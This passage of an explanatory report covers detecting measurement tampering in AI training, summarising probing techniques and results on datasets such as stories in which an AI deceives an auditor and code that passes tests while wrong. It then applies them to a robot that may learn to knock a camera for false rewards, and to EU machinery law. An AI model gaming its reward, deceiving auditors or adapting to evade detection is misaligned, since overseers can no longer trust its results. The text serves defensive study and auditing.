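| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three inquiries | The AI in the story deceives the auditor |
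| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Whether a rewritten version has three features that the condition should add | Other conditions add similar features |
| Function correctness | Is a piece of code correct? | The results of five to ten tests | Wrong code passes every test |

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. To do this well, the model may have to infer what really happened, so its internal numbers may contain the true answer. Most of their techniques use a probe, a small classifier that reads those numbers, to look for that answer.

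- Two baselines use no special method. One trains the model only on trusted examples, and the other trains it to predict the measurements on all examples. Both then rely on the model to score real positives higher.
- A trusted probe takes the model that has learned all the measurements and trains a new probe on the trusted examples alone.
- Probing for evidence of tampering uses untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, which suggests that somebody tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The probe learns to tell these from trusted examples, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.
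- "Dirtiness" probing separates trusted positives from untrusted ones. It relies on fake positives looking stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the part of the internal numbers that signals "all measurements positive". A probe trained on trusted examples then has to rely on something else, ideally the truth.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model itself but leaves some untrusted examples out of the overall prediction, so that the model has less reason to link signs of tampering with a positive result.

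Each technique's score was its AUROC for separating real positives from fake ones. Probes trained on the true answers served as a ceiling.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting whether all measurements are positive | Result for detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best but stayed far from perfect; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
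| Text properties | 0.75 | Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | No technique beat the baselines |

On the stories, the trusted probe scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake positives above real ones. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the diamond results. In one passage, the best four techniques come close to the ceiling, and in another, none do.

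### From text to a parcel shelf

The technique that did best on the stories needs failed attempts at tampering to learn from. Roger and colleagues note that their two hardest datasets lack cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence, which may be one reason for the poor results on them. A shelf with several sensors would provide such cases, for example when a parcel held above it fools the cameras but not the scale. The operator should keep these episodes even after excluding them from the agent's training, because they could help train a detector. Episodes that somebody watched from start to finish could serve as the trusted set.

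Other parts of the method are harder to transfer. The diamond dataset gives the model the whole program, including the line that rewrites a check. A robot's record contains joint angles and pictures, which may not show what turned the camera. The detector would also need a model that predicts several sensors' readings from this record. No similar benchmark with robot data appears to have been published. *CriticHack*'s check uses robot episodes, but it tests an evaluator before training starts.

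Roger and colleagues also name the fixed datasets as a limitation, since nothing in them could adapt to avoid detection the way Uesato and colleagues' agent did.

It is safer to use a detector to suggest which episodes to audit. Suppose 10 of 480 rewarded episodes are false, and a detector flags 80% of the false ones and 5% of the others. It will flag about 32 episodes, including 8 false ones. A random sample of 32 would contain fewer than one false success on average. The operator should still audit a random sample too, because the detector might never flag a new kind of tampering. The operator should use only the random sample to estimate the overall rate of false successes, since the flagged episodes would exaggerate it.

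### Responding to a false success

Suppose the auditor finds an empty shelf after an episode that earned a reward of 1. The operator should stop training the policy immediately, because every further update may use false rewards. The robot can sometimes keep working with its policy frozen if the worst result is a misplaced parcel, but it should stop altogether if the same error could injure someone.

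The operator should then preserve the evidence before anybody repairs anything. If a technician straightens the camera first, the operator loses its exact position, which could show whether the elbow, a loose bracket or a person moved it. The operator should photograph the camera and its seals, and copy the policy, the replay buffer, the evaluator's settings and the signed readings to storage that nobody on the shift can alter.

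Finding the other affected rewards takes more work. When one episode in sixteen is audited, each false success that an auditor finds represents about fifteen others that nobody checked, so deleting only that one achieves little. Earlier clean audits don't show when the problem began, because many audits can miss an intermittent fault. To find out, the operator needs evidence about the cause. If the camera turned, a program can search the stored pictures for the moment when the floor bolt's position in them changed. If the classifier mistook a reflection for a parcel, the search may have to go back to the day the packaging changed. If the cause remains unknown, the search goes back to the last full check of the channel, as it does after a broken seal.

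After the repair, the channel should pass tests with known answers, such as an empty shelf, the right parcel, the wrong parcel, a photograph and a parcel held in the gripper. The policy may have learned to knock the camera, and the repair doesn't undo that. The operator can go back to a copy from before the fault and run it with learning switched off, while someone measures the outcomes independently. If the elbow still passes close to the bracket, the bracket has to move before training resumes.

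Restoring a policy also doesn't undo what the robot did in the meantime. If the robot recorded parcels as shelved but left them on the floor, someone still has to find them. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover from faults as a safety property in its own right, partly because physical actions are typically irreversible.

### What European law requires

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will make some of this record-keeping compulsory for machines sold in the European Union. Machines already on the market under the 2006 directive it replaces may stay on the market.

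| Subject | Requirement from 20 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Data corruption | Protect software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements from accidental or intentional corruption |
| Evidence of changes | Collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in the software, and of changes to the software or its configuration |
| Logging | Keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload |
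| Self-changing behaviour | Keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, make it possible to correct at all times, and keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year |
| Learning phase | Prevent changes to settings or rules, whether by the machine or its operators, that could lead to a hazardous situation |

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the ways a machine's behaviour is meant to change. Safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour go through a stricter approval procedure involving an outside assessment body.

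These rules protect people's safety, not the accuracy of rewards. A camera that only counts parcels probably falls outside most of them. That could change if the camera's rewards train the arm to stay away from people, because false rewards could then create a hazard.

The EU's AI Act would have placed further requirements directly on machinery with high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from that part of the Act. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, cybersecurity, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The amended Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in other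 regulated products.

The new definition of a safety component also matters for reward channels. It covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Under the regulation's introductory text, AI intended only for automation, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety does not fulfil a safety function. An evaluator that scores shelved parcels would usually be AI of this kind.

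Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves workers' safeguards unsettled until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise the driver's colleague, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The one-year record of safety decisions may partly address this concern for machines that change their own behaviour. But its only legal purpose is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so the driver might never see it.

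Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes prEN 50742, a draft European standard on protecting machinery from corruption. The draft covers secure interfaces, logging and evidence collection, and maps its provisions to the Machinery Regulation. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, gained cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 revision, but they apply only where security affects the robot's safety. The standard governs the safety of the robot and its installation, so a robot could comply while learning from a camera that faces the wrong bay.
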